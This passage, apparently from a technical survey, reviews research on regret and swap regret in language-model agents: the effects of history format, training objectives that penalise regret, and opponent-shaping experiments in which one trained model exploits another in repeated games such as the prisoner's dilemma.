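The format of the history can change an agent's regret even if the model stays the same. In one of Park and colleagues' tests, two actions took turns being the better one for a while, and then one of them was always worse. When GPT-4 saw every round, it had negative regret, meaning that it did better than it would have by always playing the best single action. When it saw only total losses, its regret was much higher than that of the standard algorithms. Totals don't show the alternation or which action the agent was playing when each loss occurred, which swap regret depends on.

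Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, found that summaries can also help. Their agents repeatedly chose routes through a road network in which traffic slowed everyone down. The experiment compared eight formats, which varied in three ways:

- a full transcript or a summary;
- the agent's payoffs or its regret in each round;
- everyone's choices or only its own.

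In the routing game studied by Goodyear and colleagues, play was closer to equilibrium when agents received summaries, regret and less information about other agents. The two findings are compatible, because an agent needs to know the order of events to exploit a pattern, while agents in the routing game did better when they stopped reacting to every change. Goodyear and colleagues judged the formats by stability and closeness to equilibrium, and total regret might rank them differently.

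A model can also read only a limited amount of text at once. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (Mohri, Sanford and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that predicts the source's next move and responds to the prediction. Like any learner with low regret, the agent has to randomise, so it plays better replies with higher probability. Whether its regret is then low depends on the predictor. For example, if the predictor gives each move a probability close to its past frequency, the agent behaves much like exponential weights.

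Mohri and colleagues prove that a tiny change to any predictor that sees the whole history is enough to give a language-model agent using it low regret. If the predictor sees only a fixed number of recent moves, a tiny change is not always enough, even if the window covers a constant share of the game. Extending the window from L to L′ moves allows regret per round of order 1/√(L′ − L). With 10,000 extra moves, that is about 0.01, ignoring constants, and the bound does not improve as the game continues.

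### Training for low external regret

To remedy the failures, Park and colleagues propose a *regret-loss*, a training objective that penalises a model for its regret on randomly generated loss sequences. Training requires no labels for the correct actions. The objective gives more weight to sequences with high regret, for example in proportion to e^(kR) for regret R. If a model has regret 1 on one sequence and 3 on another, the plain average is 2, while the weighted average is 2.76 for k = 1 and 2.96 for k = 2. With many sequences and a large k, the objective approaches the worst-case regret.

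Small transformers (the type of neural network behind most language models) trained in this way had about the same regret as the follow-the-regularised-leader algorithm on the two tasks where GPT-4 had failed. GPT-4 still had lower regret in repeated games.

Some of the same researchers then adapted the idea to models that reason in words. Park, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, repeat three steps:

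1. The model plays each task several times and writes down its reasoning.
2. The trainers, who know all the rewards, calculate the regret of each run and keep the runs with the lowest regret.
3. They fine-tune the model on those runs.

They applied this method to three open models (Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, Gemma-2-9b-it and Qwen3-8B) and to GPT-4o mini. They report better decisions, including on tasks with different horizons, numbers of actions and types of reward.

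They also studied a single-layer transformer that reads and outputs numbers instead of text. They trained it on games of 25 rounds with three actions, then tested it against an adaptive source for 100 rounds. By the slopes they report, its total regret rose by about 0.43 per round, compared with 3.33 before training and 6.67 for follow the leader. Two versions of follow the regularised leader had lower rates, 0.17 and 0.33.

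During training, this transformer's parameters approached those of exponential weights. The training therefore met its objective, but a source can exploit exponential weights in games with three or more actions. It is unclear whether full language models trained this way also come to behave like exponential weights.

### Training for low swap regret

*Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (Park and Ozdaglar, July 2026) replaced external regret with swap regret in the objective. The network has one attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different points in its input. The layer has one *head* (unit) per action. The heads replace the copies in the Blum–Mansour reduction, and a final step combines their outputs as the reduction does. Training has to determine how each head should use the history.

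Park and Ozdaglar prove that, for one setting of the parameters, the network computes exactly what the Blum–Mansour method computes with exponential weights. The gradient of the training objective is zero at this setting, so gradient-based training would stop if it got there. The theorem does not show that training will reach this setting or that no other setting is better. It assumes full feedback and training losses drawn independently from a normal distribution.

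In the experiment, pairs of trained networks played 20 rounds of a weighted version of rock-paper-scissors. The table gives two measures of regret per round, using the higher of the two players' values for each. Internal regret is how much a player could have gained by replacing one action with another every time it was played, and swap regret is how much it could have gained by applying a replacement rule to all its actions.

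| Players | One replacement | Full replacement rule |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Trained networks | 0.063 | 0.096 |
| Trained networks without rescaling | 0.097 | 0.163 |
| Blum–Mansour method | 0.062 | not reported |

The full-rule figure for random players follows from their choices being independent of each other. The heads received larger inputs in training than in play, and rescaling corrects for this.

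The trained networks almost match the Blum–Mansour method on the measure with one replacement. But resistance to manipulation depends on swap regret, where they improve on random play by only about 14 per cent with rescaling and do worse than random play without it. The experiment lasted twenty rounds, which is very short for a method whose guarantee improves slowly. The networks also played only each other, so the experiment didn't test them against a source that tries to exploit them. Park and Ozdaglar leave open whether the approach works for language models of realistic size.

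### Opponent shaping

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested exploitation directly. *Opponent shaping* means acting so as to influence what another learner learns. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, and learned by PPO, a reinforcement learning method common in RLHF. Training worked as follows:

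1. The two models play an episode of 20 rounds of a game with two actions.
2. The ordinary learner updates its weights to raise its payoff per episode.
3. After five episodes, the *shaper* updates its own weights to raise its total over all five.

The shaper also sees how often each outcome has occurred across episodes, so it can learn to accept a lower payoff in one episode if this makes the other player easier to exploit in the next.

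The next table compares each game's Stackelberg value with the average payoffs per round after training. In this prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. If only one swerves, that driver gets less than the other, but if neither swerves, both do very badly.

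| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent | Stackelberg value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Matching Pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 | 3 |

In Chicken, the shaper gained nothing beyond its Stackelberg value. It went straight almost every time, and swerving was the opponent's best reply.

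In the other two games, the shaper earned far more than the Stackelberg value. Committing to a reactive strategy for the whole episode could not explain its payoff in the prisoner's dilemma either. The opponent can get at least 1 per round by always defecting, so a shaper that commits to such a strategy can average at most 3.67 against an opponent that plays a best reply.

The opponent's external regret, nearly 1 per round in both games, explains these results. In the prisoner's dilemma, its payoffs imply that it cooperated in at least 96 per cent of rounds, although defecting would have earned 1 more each time. In Matching Pennies, the shaper played heads and tails equally often, so either fixed action would have earned the opponent about 0 instead of −0.99. Low external regret would have prevented this exploitation in these two-action games, but ordinary reinforcement learning did not give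 this model low regret against a source that anticipated its updates.

The payoffs come from games played after training, but the definition of manipulable uses the shaper's average gain over the whole learning process. Garcia Segura and colleagues also adjusted the shaper's settings to the game and sometimes to the opponent. In Matching Pennies, they cut the ordinary learner's learning rate tenfold because the learner otherwise settled on predictable play. Slower learning may have made it easier to exploit.

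The shaper did about as well against opponents that started with different habits. An ordinary learner that received counts of earlier outcomes within each episode gained no advantage from them in the prisoner's dilemma or Matching Pennies, so extra information alone doesn't explain the shaper's success.

Shaping can also benefit the opponent. In one variant of the prisoner's dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. The opponent then averaged 2.86, compared with 1.00 when two ordinary learners played. The opponent still had high external regret, like the learner that always cooperated with tit-for-tat.

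### Evidence on current models

A limited search found no direct measurement of swap regret in a language model released in 2026, and none of the experiments above measures how far a source can exceed its Stackelberg value against such a model. GPT-4's failures, the exploitation of a model with 2 billion parameters, and the successes of older models don't establish whether current frontier systems are exploitable. The shaping experiments involve learning through weight updates, so they don't show whether a source could exploit a model that adapts only in context.
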